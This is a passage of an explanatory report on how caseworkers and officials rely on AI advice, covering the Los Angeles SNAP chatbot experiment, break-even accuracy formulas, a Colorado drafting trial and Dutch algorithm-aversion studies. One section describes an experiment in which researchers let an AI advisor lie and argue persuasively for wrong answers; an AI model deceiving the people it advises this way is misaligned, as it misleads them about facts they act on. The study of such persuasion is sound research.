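| B | 67.7% | 16.7% | 88.2% |
| C | 35.5% | 30.0% | 73.5% |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43 and 51 points on the two questions that most of the control group answered correctly, and by less than six points on the third. These results are stronger evidence than those from the four easy questions that wrong suggestions can make caseworkers miss questions they would usually get right. But three questions are very few, and the differences between them suggest that the effect depends heavily on the question and on how convincing the wrong answer is.

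The result also comes from fewer than 125 people. The researchers assigned 51 of the 94 caseworkers who received suggestions to the three highest accuracy levels, where each saw at most two wrong suggestions. The 26 caseworkers at the four lowest levels saw 432 of the 583 wrong suggestions, or about three-quarters. If these 26 were unusually trusting, the average would overstate the effect.

Gosciak and colleagues partly addressed this with several further analyses. When they allowed for differences between individual caseworkers and between individual questions, a wrong suggestion still lowered accuracy by about 45 points on easy questions, 33 on medium ones and 10 on hard ones, almost the same as in the simple comparison. These analyses use the same difficulty labels, so they don't remove the bias the labels cause.

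The average effect across all 35 questions doesn't depend on the labels. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 25 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for easy questions is much wider, about 29 to 61 points, and doesn't include the uncertainty from having only four of them.

The researchers were also right to restrict the main comparison to these 35 questions. When they included all 89, a wrong suggestion appeared to lower accuracy by 31 points. But the models had made usable mistakes mostly on harder questions, so that figure comes from comparing answers to hard questions with answers to a mixture of hard and easy ones.

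### From the test to a caseworker's desk

Caseworkers in the experiment had fewer ways to catch a mistake than they have at work, because they could only choose an option. In the accompanying survey, 63% reported using Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, and many ask colleagues. With Nava's real chatbot, a caseworker who had doubts about the clinic fares could also follow a link to the source.

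The experiment measures what happens when caseworkers don't check the chatbot's answers. This will sometimes happen in practice, but the experiment can't show how often. Only 17% said they used policy manuals at least once a day. A Google search may turn up an old rule or another state's, and a caseworker with a client waiting might not search at all.

In another respect, the test made wrong suggestions easier to resist. The correct answer was always one of the four or five options on the screen, so a caseworker who doubted the chatbot only had to recognize the right one. At work she would have no list of options, so she would have to notice that the chatbot's answer was wrong and then remember or find the right rule herself.

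## How accurate must an assistant be before it helps more than it harms?

On the 35 questions that some Los Angeles caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, an assistant would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time. On the questions that caseworkers usually answer correctly alone, it would have to be right about 81% of the time. Both thresholds are based on weighting every mistake equally, but an agency may consider some mistakes worse than others.

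### Scores at each level of chatbot accuracy

Gosciak and colleagues combined their ten levels of chatbot accuracy into three groups. The table shows how caseworkers scored on the whole 45-question test. The average chatbot accuracy is calculated from the number of people at each level.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
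| No suggestions | 31 | n/a | 49% | n/a |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 27 |

Even the least accurate group of chatbots helped people on average. Their suggestions were correct 63% of the time, while people working alone scored 49%.

Caseworkers remained less accurate than the chatbot, though, and the gap widened as the chatbot improved. It was 6 percentage points in the group with the least accurate chatbot, 13 in the middle group and 22 in the group with the most accurate one. Gosciak and colleagues call this persistent gap the "AI underreliance plateau". It was clearest on hard questions, where caseworkers who received only correct suggestions still rejected 35% of them. They scored 65% on these questions, compared with 22% for the control group.

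The word "plateau" also implies that scores stop rising, and there is too little data to show that. Scores rose by three points between the middle and highest groups, but judging by the paper's standard errors, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about ten. The researchers also fitted a straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.565 points to a caseworker's score. It predicts 57%, 71% and 77% for the three groups, close to the actual results.

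The difference matters to an agency deciding whether to pay for a more accurate chatbot. Going from 87% to 98% accuracy would add almost nothing to scores if they level off, but about six points if they keep rising in a straight line.

### Why caseworkers rejected right suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues believe the main cause is a lack of trust. General hostility to chatbots can't explain much, since only about 10% of participants had a negative view of them beforehand. Three-quarters of those who saw suggestions rated them very or extremely helpful. If distrust was the cause, participants probably doubted particular suggestions.

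People also underuse good advice in much simpler tasks. McCarley (2020) had participants make yes-or-no judgments with an automated aid that was fairly accurate and stated how certain it was. They used the aid poorly and gained much less from it than people gain from working with another person. So telling people how certain a system is may not be enough to get them to use its advice well.

Inattention is a weaker explanation for the plateau, which looks even flatter among the 79 Los Angeles caseworkers who passed the attention check. Their scores were 76.1% in the middle group and 76.6% in the highest. If careless clicking had caused the plateau, it should have shrunk among these caseworkers.

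Caseworkers also had no way to check a suggestion that contradicted what they believed. A quotation from the policy manual might have persuaded more of them, but the experiment did not test suggestions that cited sources.

One could object that the caseworkers did nothing wrong, and that their doubts about correct suggestions look like underreliance only in hindsight. A caseworker at the 100% level couldn't know that all 45 suggestions would be right, and the same caution would have helped her at the 53% level.

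This objection is stronger for easy questions than for hard ones. On average, caseworkers estimated that 76% of the suggestions they saw were correct. Suppose a caseworker who believes this disagrees with the chatbot, and that her errors and the chatbot's are independent. On a question she would get right 75% of the time, she and the chatbot are about equally likely to be right, so keeping her own answer is reasonable. On a question she would get right only 22% of the time, the odds are nearly 11 to one in the chatbot's favor. A cautious caseworker who knew her own limits would therefore accept almost every suggestion on hard questions.

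A caseworker may not know which questions are hard for her. The wrong options were plausible, so some caseworkers probably rejected a correct suggestion because they felt sure of a rule that doesn't exist, rather than because they distrusted the chatbot.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, unused right suggestions are a much larger problem than wrong suggestions that people follow. This is correct if we count answers. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like the 35 above, caseworkers would reject about 23 of the 85 right suggestions, and the 15 wrong ones would make them miss only about three questions that they would have got right alone. But the chatbot leaves the clients behind those three answers worse off than they would have been without it, while many of the clients behind the 23 rejected suggestions are no worse off.

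### The break-even formula

Three numbers determine whether an assistant helps on average:

- *h*, the caseworker's accuracy without a suggestion
- *c*, her accuracy after a right suggestion
- *w*, her accuracy after a wrong suggestion

If a share *a* of the suggestions are right, her average accuracy with the assistant is *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. The assistant breaks even when this equals *h*. Solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy:

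*a*\* = (*h* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For the 35 questions, *h* is 38%, *c* is 72.9% and *w* is 18.5%. The break-even accuracy is therefore 19.5 / 54.4, or about 36%. The same calculation for each level of difficulty gives very different results:

| Questions | Points lost after a wrong suggestion | Points gained after a right one | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 19.5 | 34.9 | 36% |
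| Easy | 45.3 | 10.4 | 81% |
| Medium | 31.7 | 25.2 | 56% |
| Hard | 9.2 | 45.3 | 17% |

On easy questions, one wrong suggestion cancels the benefit of more than four right ones, but on hard questions, one right suggestion makes up for almost five wrong ones.

An agency should compare each threshold with the chatbot's accuracy on the same kind of question, not with its overall score. Nava's chatbot scored 76% in free text, which is below the 81% threshold for easy questions. It could still help more than it harms on those questions, because language models seem to make fewer mistakes on questions that people find easy. Gosciak and colleagues used wrong suggestions for four of the 31 easy questions and 20 of the 30 hard ones. They left out some wrong suggestions to keep the test balanced, so these counts are only a rough guide.

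The 81% figure is also uncertain. As the last section explained, the way the researchers labeled easy questions probably exaggerates how well caseworkers answer them without help. If the true figure for *h* were 65% rather than 75%, the break-even accuracy would be 63%. The 81% estimate could also be too low. Correct suggestions added only 10 points on easy questions, and if the true gain were five points, the break-even accuracy would be 90%.

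The labeling problem does not affect the three questions that everyone in the control group answered. Their break-even accuracies are 78%, 71% and 13%. The two high values belong to the questions that most caseworkers could answer alone, which supports the general pattern but not the exact numbers.

For the test as a whole, the straight line gives a break-even accuracy of 48%. This is higher than 36% because the 35 questions were harder than the rest of the test. It is slightly below the accuracy of the worst chatbot in the experiment, so no participant in Los Angeles used an assistant inaccurate enough to test this estimate.

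In an earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. The task had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and an aid that is right 60% of the time adds little. In Los Angeles, guessing was right only 20 to 25% of the time, which is one reason a chatbot with an accuracy close to 60% could help there.

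### What the formula assumes

The formula treats *c* and *w* as fixed, so it assumes that caseworkers respond to a given suggestion in the same way however accurate the chatbot is. This was roughly true in Los Angeles, where caseworkers' rate of agreement with the chatbot didn't differ significantly with its quality. It may not stay true over months of use if caseworkers find out about the chatbot's mistakes and become more careful.

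It also depends on the quality of the suggestions, and the experiment used hand-picked ones. Ordinary right answers will be less persuasive, which raises the break-even accuracy, but wrong ones will also be easier to spot, which lowers it.

The value of *h* comes from people who couldn't use Google, a manual or a colleague. Suppose caseworkers with their usual tools would get 60% of the same questions right, and suggestions still led them to the same scores as in the experiment. The break-even accuracy would then be 76% instead of 36%. In practice, caseworkers would also use those tools to check the suggestions, so the true figure is probably lower than 76%.

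### When some mistakes cost more than others

The formula counts one spoiled answer as exactly as bad as one corrected answer is good. An agency might disagree. If it considers a spoiled answer *k* times as important as a corrected one, the break-even accuracy becomes:

*a*\* = *k*(*h* − *w*) / [*k*(*h* − *w*) + (*c* − *h*)]

With *k* = 5, the threshold rises from 36% to 74% across all 35 questions and from 81% to 96% for easy questions.

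The right value of *k* depends on the question. Gosciak and colleagues mention that language models can wrongly indicate that a client needn't report a cash gift from a relative. A client who follows that advice could receive too much in benefits and have to repay the excess. Sometimes the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Someone wrongly told that she may qualify wastes time on an application, while someone wrongly told that she doesn't may go without benefits for years. A chatbot that mostly makes the first kind of error could therefore do more good than harm even if its accuracy is below the ordinary break-even point. For the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all.

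Averages also don't show that a chatbot can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks. If 1,000 clients ask about the same medium-difficulty rule, about 460 of them get a wrong answer without a chatbot, because different caseworkers misremember the rule in different ways. With a chatbot, that number falls to about 210 if the chatbot gets the rule right, but rises to about 780 if it gets the rule wrong.

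At the break-even accuracy of 56%, the expected number is still 460, but the actual number will be either 210 or 780. Those 780 people may also have something in common, such as old age and high medical costs, so the harm could fall on one group. Colleagues are less likely to catch the mistake because they have all seen the same answer. But a shared mistake is easier to fix, because correcting the chatbot once corrects it for everyone. Testing the chatbot on the questions clients ask most often therefore protects an agency more than raising its average score by a few points.

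### The Colorado trial

The break-even formula doesn't apply directly to drafts, because they are rarely just right or wrong. Magesh and colleagues tested software that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment adjudicators and found no overall improvement in the speed or quality of their work.

Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They used the software in alternate weeks, so the researchers could compare each person's work with and without it. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the software and two without. They produced 788 drafts instead of the planned 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send.

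The software saved an average of four seconds per draft. If the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8). Reviewers had no clear preference between aided and unaided drafts (*p* = 0.37). The aided drafts were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so claimants and employers would have had more to answer.

Adjudicators apparently spent the time the software saved them on editing its drafts, particularly in complex cases. They used a draft unchanged only 22% of the time. All eight still rated the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have adopted it.

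A comparison with past work would have been equally misleading. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the original questions. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the evidence is weak, with only 90 comparisons and a *p*-value of 0.1. More importantly, the reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the software to the original questions, by 56% to 26%.

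The original questions were therefore a low standard. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The eight adjudicators, whom the agency chose, may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog to rush through and saw each case displayed more clearly. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Without an unaided group in the same trial, any improvement from these causes would have been attributed to the software.

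Reviewers also preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. The adjudicators improved the model's drafts by editing them, but the edited drafts were only about as good as their unaided ones.

The software may have helped weaker adjudicators. Two adjudicators whose drafts compared badly with their colleagues' when they worked without it said that it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. This matches the result in Los Angeles, where correct suggestions helped most on questions that caseworkers couldn't answer on their own. But the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together because of what they said about the tool afterwards.

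The trial has two other limits. Claims data had to stay on the state's secure systems, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is far weaker than current models. The claims were also old, so nobody answered the new questions. The trial therefore measured the quality of the drafts, and can't show whether the software would have led to more or fewer wrong decisions about benefits.

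### How these results compare with other experiments

In most experiments, people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the two, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

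The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, people alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI was 73% accurate, while together they reached 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

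Los Angeles fits this pattern. The chatbot was more accurate than unaided caseworkers at every level, and the combined score fell between the two in all three groups. Colorado fits less well because the adjudicators were better than the model but gained nothing overall from using it.

These older experiments mostly tested systems that classify or predict, rather than chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone also disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But a larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that newer AI has not solved the problem. It covered only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone.

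The second figure is less certain, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The first figure may be too high, since smaller experiments found larger benefits. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments found results in the same direction.

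An agency might ask why it needs caseworkers' judgment on questions that a chatbot answers more accurately. On the Los Angeles test, caseworkers would have scored higher at every level by accepting every suggestion. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing people who use AI with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. This applies to SNAP eligibility decisions, which federal law reserves for merit-system staff.

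Another option is to divide the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task had better results than those in which both did the whole task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Nava's pilot and the 40% figure

Caseworkers who can choose when to ask a chatbot already divide the work with it to some extent. Nava piloted its chatbot for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues report that about 65% of those with access used it, averaging 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. There were signs that the chatbot made learning program rules less of a burden, but the sample was small and too few caseworkers completed the final survey to be sure.

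Chen and colleagues also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. This figure comes only from the randomized experiment. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes it to the experiment and the pilot together, which could lead an agency to think that real clients received more accurate advice.

Across all levels of chatbot accuracy, suggestions raised the average score from 49% to 70.4%. That is a gain of 21 percentage points, not 40. As a share of the original score, the gain is 44%, which is the closest match to Nava's figure. The average also depends on how many caseworkers the researchers assigned to each accuracy level, and more than half of those who received suggestions had a nearly perfect chatbot. Nava's chatbot was right 76% of the time in free text, and the straight line predicts a gain of about 16 points, or 32%, at that accuracy.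 At 85%, its multiple-choice score, the predicted gain is about 21 points, or 42%.

Caseworkers' reasons for using the chatbot suggest it may be safer in daily work than in the experiment. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some didn't open it because they felt they already knew the answer, while one used it to learn about tax credits for foster youth before advising sessions. If caseworkers mostly ask about rules they don't know, they are using it where the break-even accuracy is lowest. But others used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. A caseworker who does this may already have the right answer, and a wrong reply could lead her to change it unless she follows the link to the source.

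## Can users tell how accurate their assistant is?

Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. After the test, Gosciak and colleagues asked those who had seen suggestions what percentage of the suggestions were correct. The correlation between these estimates and the true percentages was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. In other experiments, people learned to rely less on a bad assistant when someone promptly told them which answers were wrong, but caseworkers seldom get such feedback.

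### What caseworkers believed and what they did

Caseworkers estimated, on average, that their chatbot was right 76% of the time, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 60% to 95%. Based on the number of people at each accuracy level, the suggestions were right 86% of the time on average, so caseworkers underrated their chatbots by about 10 percentage points. But an estimate of 76% would be 24 points too low for the chatbot that was always right and 23 points too high for the one that was right 53% of the time.

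Caseworkers also reported using about 70% of the suggestions. How often they actually agreed with the chatbot didn't vary significantly with its quality, so Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a caseworker's general tendency to agree, not on an ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

A rough calculation supports them. On the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for some caseworkers, caseworkers followed 72.9% of the right suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they answered 18.5% of these questions correctly, so they followed at most 81.5% of the wrong suggestions. If those who rejected a wrong suggestion did at least as well as the control group, which scored 38%, then caseworkers followed at least 51% of the wrong suggestions. Their discernment, the difference between the two rates, was therefore between −9 and 22 points. The hypothetical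 Ruth, who rejected suggestions at random, scored zero on this measure, and Daniel scored 75.

### How much the 0.04 can prove

With 94 people, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.24. The experiment therefore can't rule out that caseworkers had a slight ability to judge their chatbot's quality.

The confidence interval for the correlation rules out a close match between caseworkers' estimates and their chatbots' true accuracy. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 23 points (calculated from the paper's confidence interval for the average estimate), and true accuracy had one of about 16. With a correlation of 0.04, estimates rise by only 0.6 points for every 10 points of true accuracy. At the top of the correlation's interval, they rise by 3.5 points. At that rate, caseworkers with a 98% accurate chatbot would rate it only about 13 points higher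 than others would rate a 60% accurate one, when the true difference is 38 points.

Chatbot accuracy varied enough that the correlation would have been well above zero if caseworkers could generally tell a 60% accurate chatbot from a 98% accurate one. Of the 94 caseworkers, 51 saw chatbots between 96% and 100% accurate, which nobody could be expected to tell apart because they differ by at most two mistakes. But the other 43 saw chatbots from 53% to 93% accurate, and the standard deviation of true accuracy was about the same as it would have been with equal numbers of caseworkers at all ten levels.

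The paper gives the correlation for caseworkers who passed the attention check as 0.13 in a chart and 0.013 in the caption below it. One of these must be a misprint, but neither is distinguishable from zero with fewer than 60 people in the group.

### Why caseworkers who trusted the chatbot scored higher

Caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate did better on the test. Among caseworkers whose chatbots were equally accurate, each extra 10 points of perceived accuracy went with a score about 2.7 points higher. This seems odd, because these differences in belief didn't reflect any difference in the chatbots' actual accuracy.

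Gosciak and colleagues explain this by noting that even the least accurate chatbot was right more often than caseworkers working alone. Caseworkers who followed more suggestions would tend to score higher, whether or not they had good reason to trust the suggestions.

Suppose two caseworkers would each get 49% of the questions right alone, and both have a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. They choose at random which suggestions to follow, and answer the other questions as if they had seen no suggestion. The one who follows 60% of the suggestions will score about 68%, and the one who follows 80% will score about 74%. The more trusting caseworker would score less than one point higher than the other with the 53% chatbot, and about two points lower with a chatbot that is right only 40% of the time.

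Another possible explanation is that trust partly results from knowledge. A caseworker who knows SNAP well will recognize more of the correct suggestions as correct, so she will both score higher and think better of the chatbot. The data fit this explanation at least as well, because once the researchers controlled for perceived accuracy, the share of suggestions that caseworkers said they had used did not significantly predict their scores. But these self-reports were probably imprecise, and both explanations may be true.

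Trusting an assistant more is no advantage when it is often wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 adults recruited online answered six factual questions using a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Over all six questions, the two effects nearly canceled out. Participants reported their trust after the questions, so their experience of the chatbot may have influenced it.

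An agency could easily misread such results. If the agency tests an accurate chatbot, the staff who trust it most will seem to judge its accuracy best, but they may trust it just as much after a change in the law makes many of its answers wrong.

### How many mistakes a caseworker can notice

Over 45 questions, an 80% accurate chatbot makes nine mistakes and a 96% accurate one makes two. A caseworker who knows half the answers can notice only about half of these mistakes, so she sees four or five from the first chatbot and one from the second.

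If she assumes that every suggestion she didn't catch was right, she will put the first chatbot's accuracy at 90% and the second's at 98%, shrinking the difference between them from 16 points to eight. She could avoid this error by counting only the questions she knows the answers to, but she would still sometimes misjudge the chatbots by chance. If she has a 50% chance of noticing each mistake, she has a 9% chance of noticing two or fewer from the worse chatbot and a 25% chance of noticing both from the better one.

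The example is too optimistic, because it assumes the chatbot is as likely to be wrong on questions the caseworker can answer as on questions she can't. The wrong suggestions in Los Angeles were mostly on harder questions. Allowing for lucky guesses, caseworkers in the control group knew the answers to only about 17% of these questions. At that rate, she would notice one or two mistakes out of nine, and probably none out of two.

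A caseworker may also see mistakes that aren't there. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots answered about 11 of the 45 questions wrong, although almost every suggestion was right. If they rejected correct suggestions on those questions because they believed a different rule applied, they would have counted far more false mistakes than real ones. This could explain why the average estimate was too low and why the correlation was near zero, since the number of false mistakes depends on what the caseworker wrongly believes, not on how good her chatbot is.

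Unfamiliar questions are common at work too. In the survey, 48% of caseworkers said that at least once a week they came across questions they couldn't answer. A chatbot is most useful for these questions, but caseworkers are also least able to judge its answers to them.

### Feedback that comes late or never

People could still learn how accurate a chatbot is if they later found out which answers were wrong. A nonprofit caseworker often won't find out, because the agency may never hear of an expense that she wrongly told a client not to claim. If she wrongly tells a 45-year-old client with no disability that clinic fares count, the eligibility worker may refuse the deduction, but the caseworker will hear about it only if the client comes back. A chatbot that is too strict can therefore seem more accurate than one that is too generous, because fewer of its mistakes are discovered.

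The outcome of a case is also a poor test of any single piece of advice. An agency may refuse an application because a pay stub was missing, even if everything the chatbot said was right. Appeals and audits give unemployment adjudicators better feedback, but only on decisions that someone contests or that fall into the audit sample.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,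 and others did not.

The table shows how many participants adopted the AI advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and participants | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 psychology students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 psychology students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 203 psychology students | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% |
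| 3: the same group | No | 38% | n/a | 48% |
| 4: 140 US adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | n/a |

Participants who received feedback relied much less on an advisor that had been wrong. An advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times when participants received no feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment was not statistically significant.

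The third experiment is the strongest because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The advisor also had a harder task. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question, and in the first, about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In the third, participants were right and on average 95% confident, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer.

Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. This is closer to the setup in Los Angeles, where caseworkers couldn't talk to the chatbot. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but feedback again helped students distinguish accurate sources from inaccurate ones. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

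The fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisors, who were other participants, and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a track record, the AI persuaded participants who disagreed with it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes.

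Students who noticed an advisor's mistakes did not always stop following it. In the second experiment, students had no feedback but still rated the always-correct advisor as making fewer mistakes than the other two, yet they followed all three about equally often. Students in the first experiment had feedback and rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its answer. A staff survey can therefore mislead an agency in either direction, since these students followed an advisor they rated badly and the Colorado adjudicators praised software that brought no overall gain.

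The percentages probably don't apply to casework. The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which no agency would do. The participants had no clients, no money at stake, and only five short conversations. Caseworkers use a tool for months and may slowly learn its weaknesses, but they would have to learn from the patchy feedback described above, which these experiments did not test.

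Experience may not protect them either. In the same experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the advisor on it, though they answered more questions correctly on their own. Confidence helped participants keep right answers, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so caseworkers' confidence in rules they use every day is probably a better guide to whether they are right.

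### Why right and wrong answers sound alike

A caseworker has a reason to look up a rule when a colleague hesitates, but a chatbot usually gives no such warning, because it can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models also rarely decline to answer, so they give wrong answers to many questions they could have left unanswered.

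Steyvers and colleagues found that this wording hides useful information. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities. People's confidence was further from the true accuracy and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They then chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's confidence generally remained less accurate than the models'.

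So part of the problem is how chatbots phrase their answers, not the people who read them. Better wording can't fully solve it, because a model's confidence only imperfectly predicts which answers are wrong.

A friendly tone may make people agree with a chatbot more often, whether it is right or wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and half had a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, a cheerful opening and an offer to help further. People with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasize this result, but the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, and that increase only narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm tone didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers participants gave when the chatbot was wrong.

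Participants could check any answer on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. For most people, checking or not checking was a habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People with more trust in chatbots checked less.

Opening more of these pages didn't predict better answers either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions with confusing search results. A policy manual that states the rule plainly should be more useful, but only if the caseworker opens it.

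People were more likely to consult ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. That belief helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but it also led them to reject many of its correct answers. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided the chatbot was wrong.

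## Do civil servants defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert?

Experiments so far have found little evidence that civil servants defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, 4.8% followed an algorithm's score and 8.6% followed the same score when it came from human experts. American officer cadets and a group of public managers treated the two sources about equally. But most of these experiments test whether the source of advice matters. Officials who trust an algorithm no more than a human expert may still follow incorrect advice from both.

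### Three teachers and two contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three online experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants played board members of a fictional high school. The school could keep only two of three teachers who had been on trial for a year, and participants had to choose whose contract not to renew. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation. The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens, who could face such a decision in real life because Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents.

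Participants saw a table showing each teacher's predicted future performance, scored from 1 to 10, and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer, which was positive, mixed or negative. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the one with the 4 never had the negative evaluation. Participants who went by the score would therefore dismiss a different teacher from those who went by the evaluation.

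The researchers told about half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Date | Algorithm's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
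| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, between 77% and 89% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

The source of the score made no detectable difference among citizens. In the two citizen samples combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the experts. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about four percentage points, but an increase close to that size is still possible and would be large relative to 10.5%.

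The civil servants came from ministries, local government, water boards, defense and the police. They were less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts; about 32 people followed the algorithm and 59 followed the experts. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006), although these numbers are small.

The survey's timing probably matters, because it went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

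Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that civil servants were reacting to the scandal and had no deeper distrust of algorithms. The subgroup only weakly supports this conclusion. If the two versions were about equally common among the remaining civil servants, roughly 4% of them followed the algorithm and 8.5% followed the experts. That gap is bigger than the one among the 498, but so few people followed either score that the difference between the subgroups could also be due to chance.

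### A Moroccan-Dutch name

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, in this case to advice that fits an ethnic stereotype. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, like the other two. For the rest, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. These are the shares who dismissed her:

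| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

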